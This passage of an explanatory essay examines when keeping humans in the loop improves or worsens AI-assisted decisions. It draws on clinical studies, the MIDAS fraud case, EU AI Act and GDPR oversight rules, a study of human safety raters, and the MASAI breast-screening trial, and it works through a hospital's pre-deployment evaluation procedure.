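A convincing story could even do harm if it discourages people from appealing. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding a person might therefore make a decision seem more legitimate even if the person's reasons were false. In the same study, people cared far more about whether the data had been gathered for that decision or aggregated by a third party.

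In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina asks more of the decision-maker, arguing that anyone who decides responsibly with AI has an obligation to evaluate whether its output is a good reason to act. But a doctor who evaluates the reasons properly should usually defer to an AI that has proved better on every relevant kind of case, including those where its answer looks doubtful.

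Explaining an AI system's answer takes time but doesn't make the answer less accurate. The choice is harder when nobody can understand the most accurate system. In parole decisions, it may be worth using a less accurate system if prisoners can challenge its reasons, partly because successful challenges correct errors. The same argument justifies giving up much less accuracy in medicine, because most patients would rather have a correct diagnosis than a well-explained wrong one.

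### Respecting people's dignity

Some people think it is degrading for a machine to decide something important about a person. Legal scholar Lee Bygrave worries that decision-makers will treat people's "data shadows" as more authoritative than the people themselves. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of this argument. In the stronger version, the mere presence of a human decision-maker shows respect. Legal scholar Tal Zarsky dismisses this view as "neo-Luddite".

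In the weaker version, a human decision-maker matters because they can, for example, listen to someone's side of the story or make an exception. They need time to listen and authority to act. A clerk who can only repeat that the system doesn't allow something can't offer a hearing or an exception.

It's hard to say how many errors respect for dignity is worth, but in medicine, patients can decide for themselves. A hospital could tell them the error rates with and without a doctor making the final judgment, and let each patient choose. Someone who prefers a doctor can reasonably accept the extra risk, but it would be odd to impose that risk on other patients for the sake of those patients' dignity.

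Criminal sentencing is different because the defendant isn't the only person affected. Crootof and colleagues suggest that dignity and the need for reasons could favor keeping judges at the center of sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately. That is plausible, since predicting reoffending is only part of deciding what sentence someone deserves. *AI Ethics beyond Compliance* (2025) summarizes a similar argument by Max Parks, that optimization can't replace the moral understanding people gain from living among others. Dignity might therefore justify a considerable loss of predictive accuracy in sentencing, but it doesn't justify any loss of accuracy in a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because the targets aren't people.

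### Slowing decisions down

A person's slowness can be useful when a fast system could do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. Crootof and colleagues give the example of requiring a person to approve individual trades in high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell in fractions of a second. The person needs the authority to withhold approval but may not need any skill at trading.

A compulsory delay would often slow a system down as well as a person would, without introducing human errors. A person is more useful for limiting how *much* a system does. For example, if police officers had to review every facial recognition search, the force could run only as many searches as its officers could review. The reason for slowing a system down justifies losing time, but not getting worse answers. In emergency medicine, even the lost time could kill someone.

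### Does human oversight correct anything?

Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies of this kind from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. These policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't.

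Green argues that this makes the policies worse than useless, because they let an agency adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a person will check its decisions. The person can't check them properly, so the flaws remain, and front-line staff take the blame when something goes wrong. Green also points out that overseers have many cases to review and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

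The clinical studies discussed earlier only partly support this pessimism. When the radiologists overrode the AI on knee scans, they were wrong more often than right, but the colorectal endoscopists' overrides were mostly right. We therefore can't conclude that people can never oversee an AI system.

A Michigan program for detecting unemployment fraud shows both the value and the limits of human review. The state's software, MIDAS, accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Among accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong. The reviewed cases may have been of a different kind, but the reviewers probably prevented some false accusations. They also let many through, so an agency that pointed to its human reviewers as a safeguard would have misled the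 public. After a lawsuit, Michigan agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but that alone would not have solved the problem.

Green would shift much of the burden of oversight from individuals to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it. It is reasonable to demand such evidence for every role in this section. For example, a hospital that keeps doctors involved in case its AI fails can insert deliberately faulty outputs and count how many the doctors notice.

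### Where errors kill

Suppose a screening program reads a million scans a year, and the AI is better than the doctors on every kind of scan. With Team B's error rates, keeping the doctors involved adds 2,000 errors a year. If one in a hundred of those errors causes a death, 20 people die each year who would have lived if the AI had decided alone.

Those 20 people came to find out whether they had cancer. The people running the program had a more accurate way to tell them and chose not to use it. The patients gained nothing from a doctor's signature on the report or from the thought that a human had made the decision. We wouldn't let a hospital prescribe a less effective drug because patients found its packaging reassuring. On this view, keeping a less accurate process for symbolic reasons wrongs the people who die because of it.

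The deaths are also easy to overlook because the 20 victims, unlike the radiologists whose jobs are at risk, can't be identified in advance. Crootof and colleagues note that people sometimes stay in the loop only to protect their jobs, and that professionals often disguise this motive as concern about errors. Protecting doctors' jobs is hard to defend if those doctors injure more patients. EDRM's *Robophobia* (2022) discusses a law review article that goes further and recommends keeping biased human decision-makers out of the loop.

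Rawls's principle that small advantages for many people can't outweigh grave sacrifices by a few earlier supported limits on errors within a small group. Here it counts against human involvement, because 20 people die so that a million can each get a little reassurance.

A hospital can't defend human review by pointing out that it already accepts some preventable deaths, for instance when it refuses to pay for very expensive treatments. Those refusals free up money for the health of other patients, whereas a review that adds errors also takes up doctors' time. A stronger defense is that the AI's advantage is only 0.2 points, so one undetected fault could erase it. This is the argument from resilience again, and the hospital would have to show that its doctors actually catch such faults.

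For diagnosis, the objection seems right. A hospital in this position should have its doctors explain the AI's answers, monitor its results and stop it when it fails. It should let them change individual answers only when this prevents more errors than it causes or when an informed patient asks for it. The objection is weaker in sentencing, because a court owes a defendant more than accurate predictions, and it doesn't apply anywhere that the person adds no errors.

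### What European law requires

The law may not leave the hospital this choice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives in its amended form, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
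- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

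Article 14 doesn't mention complementarity, and a team can satisfy either standard without the other. Team B lacks complementarity but could comply with Article 14 if the person understood the system and could override it. If a clinic's software always averaged the doctor's probability with the AI's and issued the result as final, the team might achieve complementarity but would not comply, because the doctor could not disregard the AI.

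People with the power to override the AI also don't have to use that power often. Under Article 14, oversight should aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a hospital could train its doctors to override the AI only where their overrides have proved reliable. The article warns against relying too much on AI but not against relying on it too little, which is a notable gap given how many of the clinicians' overrides in the earlier studies were mistaken.

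Crootof and colleagues criticized the 2021 draft of the Act because it didn't require organizations to train the people overseeing the AI they use, or to give those people authority. Article 26 of the final version requires these organizations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives both dates.

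Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on them if it is based *solely* on automated processing. There are exceptions, such as when someone has explicitly consented, but even then they can ask for a person to intervene, state their own point of view and contest the decision.

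Green explains that the word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organization might avoid the rule by having someone rubber-stamp the algorithm's decisions. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023 by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. But the GDPR doesn't require the person who intervenes to be more accurate than the software, and Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of their review.

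### People judging AI outputs for safety

AI companies also need people to judge the outputs of AI systems, for example whether a chatbot has lied or an AI agent's plan is dangerous. The companies use these judgments to train their systems, so a mistaken judgment can teach a system to behave badly. Since AI can judge these outputs too, the companies, like a hospital, must ask whether people still add anything.

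In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues reported that people could still add a good deal. They compared 416 paid raters with AI models on nearly 4,000 questions relevant to safety. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and the AI was right 65.3%. But on 12.7% of all the questions, the people were right and the AI was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

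So the AI was better on average but not on every kind of question, and keeping people involved may still improve accuracy. A second AI model would help less than a person, because the two models that Shi and colleagues tested tended to share more mistakes with each other than with people. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which AI was right less than 70% of the time, so people may have less to add on tasks that AI handles well.

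Nobody has yet found a reliable way to use what the people know. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, mostly based on how confident each was. Even when they picked the best rule for each setup after seeing the results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two alone.

Giving people AI assistance didn't solve the problem either. In one version, the AI suggested three possible answers with a short argument for each. People's overall accuracy barely changed, but their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong fell from 37% to 21%. In another version, the AI broke each question into smaller ones and usually filled in the answers itself. Overall accuracy rose by two points, but accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong fell from 36% to 22%. People also became worse at recognizing unsafe plans in both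 versions.

The researchers didn't assign raters to these conditions at random, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference. Still, developers who want people to catch an AI system's mistakes should probably collect their judgments before showing them the system's output.

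## How would an institution apply a conditional standard before deployment?

An institution would list its options, set minimum requirements before seeing any results, measure every option on the same cases, discard those that don't meet the requirements, and compare the rest on errors and cost. It would also decide in advance what would make it test again. Ferrario and colleagues recommend what to measure and report but don't put the steps in order. The order matters because a hospital that sees the error rates first can pick requirements that suit the system it already wants to buy.

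Suppose a hospital classifies 10,000 cases a year, 80% from patients in group A and 20% from patients in group B. Its doctors currently do this alone, and the hospital is considering an AI system.

### Listing the options

Most studies of complementarity compare a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. A hospital can also *route* cases, which means letting the AI decide some and people decide the others. The routing rule can only use information available before the decision, such as the AI's confidence. In this example, the AI decides the roughly half of cases it is most confident about, and a doctor decides the others with the AI's help.

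AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a form of routing for breast cancer screening in which low-risk scans skip the radiologist. This routing cut the workload by 62.1% for ordinary digital mammograms and by 65.5% for tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast. It found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women with ordinary mammograms, but also raised the share of women called back for more tests. The researchers want further study of whether it is safe and legal to leave low-risk scans unread by a radiologist.

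Even if the law forbids using the AI alone, the hospital should measure how well the AI performs on its own. Otherwise the hospital can't tell whether its doctors make the AI's answers better or worse.

### Setting the requirements first

The hospital in the example sets three requirements. Total errors must not rise. No group may do worse than it does now, which is one of several fairness rules the hospital could have chosen. Extra staff time must prevent at least 0.125 errors per hour (λ = 0.125), or one error per eight-hour day.

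If the hospital waited for the results before setting the limit, someone who liked a protocol with an 11% error rate in group B could propose an 11% limit, which would sound as reasonable as 10%.

The hospital can check some requirements without a test. If the system predicts billing codes instead of illness, or if nobody will be responsible for its decisions, the hospital can reject the plan before spending money on measurement.

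### Measuring every option on the same cases

The framework that Campagner and colleagues applied to the seven clinical studies needs four records for each case: the person's own judgment, the AI's output, the final decision and the true answer, which may come from a biopsy or a panel of experts. The person must give their own judgment before seeing the AI's output, or it won't show what they would have decided alone.

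Even then, a doctor who knows the AI's answer is coming may take less care over the initial judgment. That would make unaided doctors look worse than they are. A hospital can check this by having some doctors work through a sample of the cases with no AI at all.

A hospital can make a useful first estimate of the routed protocol's results from these records by taking the AI's answer for the confident cases and the team's answer for the others. But people may behave differently when they know which cases reach them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues deliberately used this effect in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, expecting radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew were low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on scans they knew were high-risk. A hospital should therefore test the routed protocol itself before relying on the estimate.

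### Discarding and comparing

The hospital gets these results.

| | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Minutes per case | Total errors | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone (now) | 8% | 10% | 5 | 840 | 833 |
| AI alone | 5% | 12% | 0.2 | 640 | 33 |
| Team | 4% | 11% | 6 | 540 | 1,000 |
| Routed protocol | 4.8% | 9% | 3 | 564 | 500 |

The team makes the fewest errors and achieves complementarity, with 100 fewer errors than the AI alone. But it makes 220 errors in group B, where the doctors now make 200, so it breaks the group rule. The AI alone makes 240 errors in that group and also breaks the rule. The routed protocol makes 180 there and is the only new option that passes.

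Complementarity wouldn't have separated the team from the routed protocol, which also makes fewer errors than either the doctors or the AI alone.

Suppose the hospital had ignored the group rule and gone straight to efficiency. Ferrario and colleagues measure the gain against the better single member, here the AI. Compared with the AI alone, the team prevents 100 errors in 967 extra hours, or 0.10 per hour. The routed protocol prevents 76 errors in 467 extra hours, or 0.16 per hour. A λ of 0.125 lies between the two rates, so the hospital would reject the team and keep the routed protocol.

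That is the right choice, but the reasoning is wrong. The hospital's own rule forbids using the AI alone, so the hours that would save aren't available. With a λ of 0.2, the same calculation would have led the hospital to reject the routed protocol too. It might then have stayed with unaided doctors, who make more errors and take longer.

The hospital should compare the routed protocol with current practice, in which doctors work alone. The protocol makes 276 fewer errors and takes 333 fewer hours, so the hospital can prefer it without deciding how many hours an avoided error is worth.

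The hospital needs an exchange rate between errors and hours if more than one new option passes. For example, it could let the AI decide every case in group A and leave group B to the doctors. This plan would result in 600 errors and take 193 hours, and neither group would do worse than now. The routed protocol would prevent 36 more errors than this plan but take 307 more hours, which is 0.117 errors prevented per extra hour. With an exchange rate (λ) of 0.125 errors per hour, the hospital would narrowly prefer the new plan.

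Whether the hospital should consider such a plan depends on what the groups are. Sending group B's scans to a doctor is sensible if those patients were scanned on an older machine. But if group B is an ethnic minority, deciding by ethnicity who sees a doctor is hard to defend and may be illegal, and group B would gain nothing from the new technology. The hospital should settle this when it lists its options.

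### How much can a small group show?

Group B has only 2,000 cases, and the differences within it are small. Suppose the routed protocol corrects 80 of the doctors' errors in group B and introduces 60 new ones. That is a net reduction of 20 errors, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 43 fewer errors to 3 more. If the team corrects 60 errors and introduces 80, the interval runs from 3 fewer to 43 more. The hospital therefore can't be certain that it was right to pass the routed protocol or to fail the team.

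An institution could reject a protocol only if it makes a group worse by a statistically significant amount. The team would then pass, since its interval includes zero. This rule also rewards careless testing, because a small enough test will almost never find a significant difference.

The opposite rule, that no group may look worse in the test, is too strict. Suppose a hospital checks five groups, and a new protocol makes no difference to any of them. Each group has roughly an even chance of looking slightly worse, so the protocol has only about a 3% chance of passing.

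Researchers running clinical trials handle this by fixing in advance a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest worsening they will accept. The new treatment passes if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin. Suppose the hospital sets a margin of half a percentage point for group B, or 10 extra errors in 2,000 cases. The routed protocol passes because its interval goes no higher than 3 extra errors, but the team fails because it could plausibly cause 43.

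Under this rule, the hospital has to collect enough data to show that a protocol is safe. If it had tested only 1,000 cases, 200 of them from group B, and found the same error rates, the protocol would fail because the hospital couldn't rule out that routing raised group B's error rate by almost 3 percentage points. For the protocol to have an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need about 2,400 cases from group B. It can test more cases from group B than the group's share of patients, then weight the overall error rate to match the actual patient mix.

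A margin can also let standards slip over time. If each new version of a protocol is allowed to be half a point worse than the last, four updates could make group B two points worse without breaking the rule. The hospital should keep comparing group B with the original 10%.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammogram reading, followed much of this procedure. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, on scans scoring 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

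The researchers stated in advance that the trial would succeed if its main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*, was no more than 20% higher with AI (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry). Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

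Lång and colleagues also set a minimum for safety which, unlike complementarity, was an absolute standard. They checked the results after about 80,000 women had joined, and could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It was finding 6.1 (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 6.9).

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The best estimate is a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial succeeded because 18% is within the 20% margin, though it would have failed on the same data if the margin had been 15%.

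With AI, screening also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, concludes that the trial confirms a role for AI-supported reading but notes that the fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant.

Lång and colleagues chose the 20% margin by considering both interval cancers and workload, so it implies a trade-off between the two. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it. The AI group needed about 920 fewer readings per 1,000 women, which would save a radiologist about 18 hours at their assumed rate of 50 readings an hour. A 20% rise in interval cancers would be about 0.35 more per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed up to one extra interval cancer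 for every 50 or so hours saved.

This figure is rough because nobody measured the time saved. The best estimate is also that interval cancers fell, but a hospital that wants to copy the trial's margin should still ask whether it accepts that trade-off. The answer depends partly on what radiologists would do with the hours saved. Jessie Gommers suggests in AJMC (2026) that they could do other clinical tasks, which might shorten patients' waiting times. Lång and colleagues say that someone still has to determine how much a reduced workload is worth.

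The trial can't show complementarity because neither of its two groups tested the AI alone. Lång and colleagues add that the AI never analyzed the scans in the standard group, so there are no AI results to compare with the radiologists' unaided readings.

The risk scores give a partial view of how the AI might have done alone. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 2,875 had scans that scored 10, and these women had 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. If the AI had recalled them all for further tests, it would have recalled more than three times as many women as the radiologists did (861) and still missed 36 of the cancers the radiologists found. If it had recalled only the 490 women with the very highest scores, it would have found at least 136 cancers.

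Neither cutoff seems to have done better than the radiologists, but one between the two might have. The comparison is also unfair to both sides. The radiologists had seen the AI's scores, and some women whom the AI flagged but the radiologists didn't recall may have had cancer. A fair test would run the AI silently on the scans in the standard group and follow the women for two years, without leaving any woman's diagnosis to the software.

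The lack of an AI-alone arm doesn't weaken the case for replacing standard reading with AI-supported reading, because the trial compared those two options. But it is a serious limitation for anyone using the trial to argue that radiologists are or aren't still needed.

A hospital with a rule protecting ethnic groups would need to check separately whether it is met, because the trial's researchers didn't collect data on race or ethnicity. The improvement in the share of cancers caught was consistent across ages and breast densities. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose scans are harder to read, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that 71.1% of cancers were caught with AI and 60% without it.

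Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or *overdiagnosis* (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). The expert panel thinks the extra cancers reflect a real benefit, because most were small and invasive. Lång and colleagues were more cautious at the interim stage. Radiologists with AI had found 60 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the standard group. Some cancers of this kind never become dangerous.

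Sixteen mostly experienced radiologists did all the reading at a single center, with one brand of scanner. A hospital with less experienced staff would have to run its own test, especially because most scans in the AI group had only one human reader.

### What should trigger another test?

A new version of the software is the clearest trigger for reassessment. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the versions were about equal, at 45.0% and 44.5%.

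The new version seems better, but it would also change the radiologists' work. Under MASAI's rules, 6.5% of these cancers would be in scans that only one radiologist reads, down from 12.9%. Radiologists who find a cancer half as often in those scans might search them less carefully. A hospital can't tell from the software's scores whether that would happen.

Some triggers for retesting are harder to notice. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) warns that a medical device can get worse because another company has changed a general-purpose AI model inside it. It also lists changes in the patient population, fatigue from checking outputs, and the loss of clinical knowledge through overreliance. Some of these problems develop slowly and may not appear in early testing, so a hospital should also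 retest at fixed intervals, even when nothing seems to have changed.

Between full tests, the hospital can audit a sample of cases each month. The routed protocol in the example errs on 5.6% of cases, so an audit of 500 cases should find about 28 errors. If the hospital retests whenever an audit finds 40 or more, about one audit in 50 will be a false alarm. If the protocol became as inaccurate as the unaided doctors had been, each audit would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting it.

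But a random sample of 500 would include only about 100 cases from group B. If the error rate there rose from 9% to 12%, the audit would find about 3 more errors a month, which is too few to notice. The hospital would need to sample group B more heavily, as it did in the original test.

The plan should also specify what happens while the hospital investigates. If doctors are to take over, the hospital needs enough of them, and they need to have stayed in practice at working alone. The routed protocol saves 333 hours a year compared with current practice, but if the hospital reassigns all of those hours, it will have trouble getting them back at short notice.

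### The reporting checklist

Ferrario and colleagues want designers to deliver a completed checklist with any system that people will use with an AI. Its 14 items ask for the following:

- **Scope and protocol:** the intended use, the cases the system shouldn't handle, how people consult the AI, and what happens when they disagree with it.
- **Users:** who may use the system, how often they train, which of its typical errors the training covers, and how someone checks their competence.
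- **Results:** the error rates of the person, the AI and the team, whether they achieve complementarity, how large the gain is, and whether it lasts.
- **Groups:** the same error rates for each relevant group, along with how well stated confidence matches accuracy.
- **Cost:** the time or money involved, how the designers estimated it, the value of λ, how they chose it, and when they will review it.
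- **Uncertainty and validity:** when an uncertain prediction goes to a person, and why the target and data suit the decision.
- **Fairness:** the reasons for the chosen fairness criterion, how often audits take place, and who must act if one finds a disparity.
- **After deployment:** software versions, events that trigger a new evaluation, incident reports, and who is responsible for outcomes.

The hospital in the example could fill in most of this list from its test. Ferrario and colleagues call it minimal and expect some fields to need more.

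A hospital should add at least three things to the checklist. The first is confidence intervals for the error rates, because without them a designer could report 9% in group B without saying whether the figure came from 2,000 cases or 50. The second is a record of when the designers set their requirements. The third is information on current practice and other protocols, since the checklist covers only the person, the AI and the team. The person alone is often the same as current practice, but in Sweden current practice was two radiologists reading each scan.

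The checklist also has no pass mark. A designer could complete it by documenting a 20% error rate in group B, a vague audit plan and a λ chosen last week. The checklist gives a hospital the information it needs to apply its requirements, but the hospital still needs to have those requirements in place.

### Should regulators require complementarity?

Ferrario and colleagues think regulators shouldn't make complementarity a yes-or-no test, because companies would then aim to pass it instead of making the whole process reliable. They want regulators to require continuing duties, such as monitoring, reporting incidents, documenting updates, retesting after changes and keeping users competent. They also want these requirements to be proportionate, so a human-AI team with a small or fragile gain would face tighter limits on its use and stronger oversight.

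The example supports them. A regulator that required complementarity would approve the team, although it makes group B worse.

Companies could also influence the comparison by choosing the cutoff that turns the AI's score into a decision, since the AI's error rate when working alone depends on it. In MASAI, the AI alone would have recalled 2,875 women at one cutoff and 490 at another. To make its team look complementary, a company could choose a poor cutoff for the AI alone, then point out how much better the radiologists did with the AI's help. A regulator could prevent this by setting the cutoff itself, but would have to do so for every product.

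A supporter of the requirement could reply that companies and hospitals often claim that a person checks the AI's decisions, and the public assumes this improves them. If the AI is more accurate alone, the claim is misleading, and the person may be there mainly to take the blame. Requiring complementarity would force companies to prove that the human check works. It would also be easier to enforce than a general duty to be reliable, because a regulator needs only three error rates to check compliance. Without a clear rule, companies can formally meet their monitoring duties without ever finding out whether their users improve the decisions.

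This is a good argument for making companies measure and publish the three error rates, but not for banning teams that, like Team B earlier, do slightly worse than the AI and much better than unaided people. A regulator could require the figures for each group and forbid a company to advertise human review as improving accuracy unless its results show that it does. The public would then learn when the human check doesn't improve accuracy, and hospitals could still use a team that makes fewer errors than their doctors do now.

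Existing guidance for medical devices recommends something close to this, but not separate figures for the AI alone and the person alone. *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), which the US FDA wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts, contains ten principles. The seventh applies when a device has a "human in the loop" and emphasizes the performance of the human-AI team rather than just the model in isolation. It doesn't say that the team must do better than the model, so a company could follow it by showing that doctors with the device do well enough, even if the device alone does better.

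The eighth principle calls for tests under clinically relevant conditions that account for important subgroups and use by the human-AI team. In the example, a company that followed both principles would probably discover that the team makes outcomes worse for group B, but neither principle specifies how much worse is too much. The tenth covers monitoring after deployment. FDA (2024) added principles on transparency that build on the seventh.

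These principles are meant to guide good practice and aren't binding. The international draft likewise describes itself as neither regulation nor guidance, but it lists both relying too much on AI and relying too little on it as risks. A manufacturer that followed it would therefore have to look for doctors who override good advice as well as doctors who accept bad advice. To count either kind of mistake, the manufacturer would need the same four records for each case as the hospital in the example. It could then use those records to calculate, with almost no extra work, whether the team achieved complementarity.
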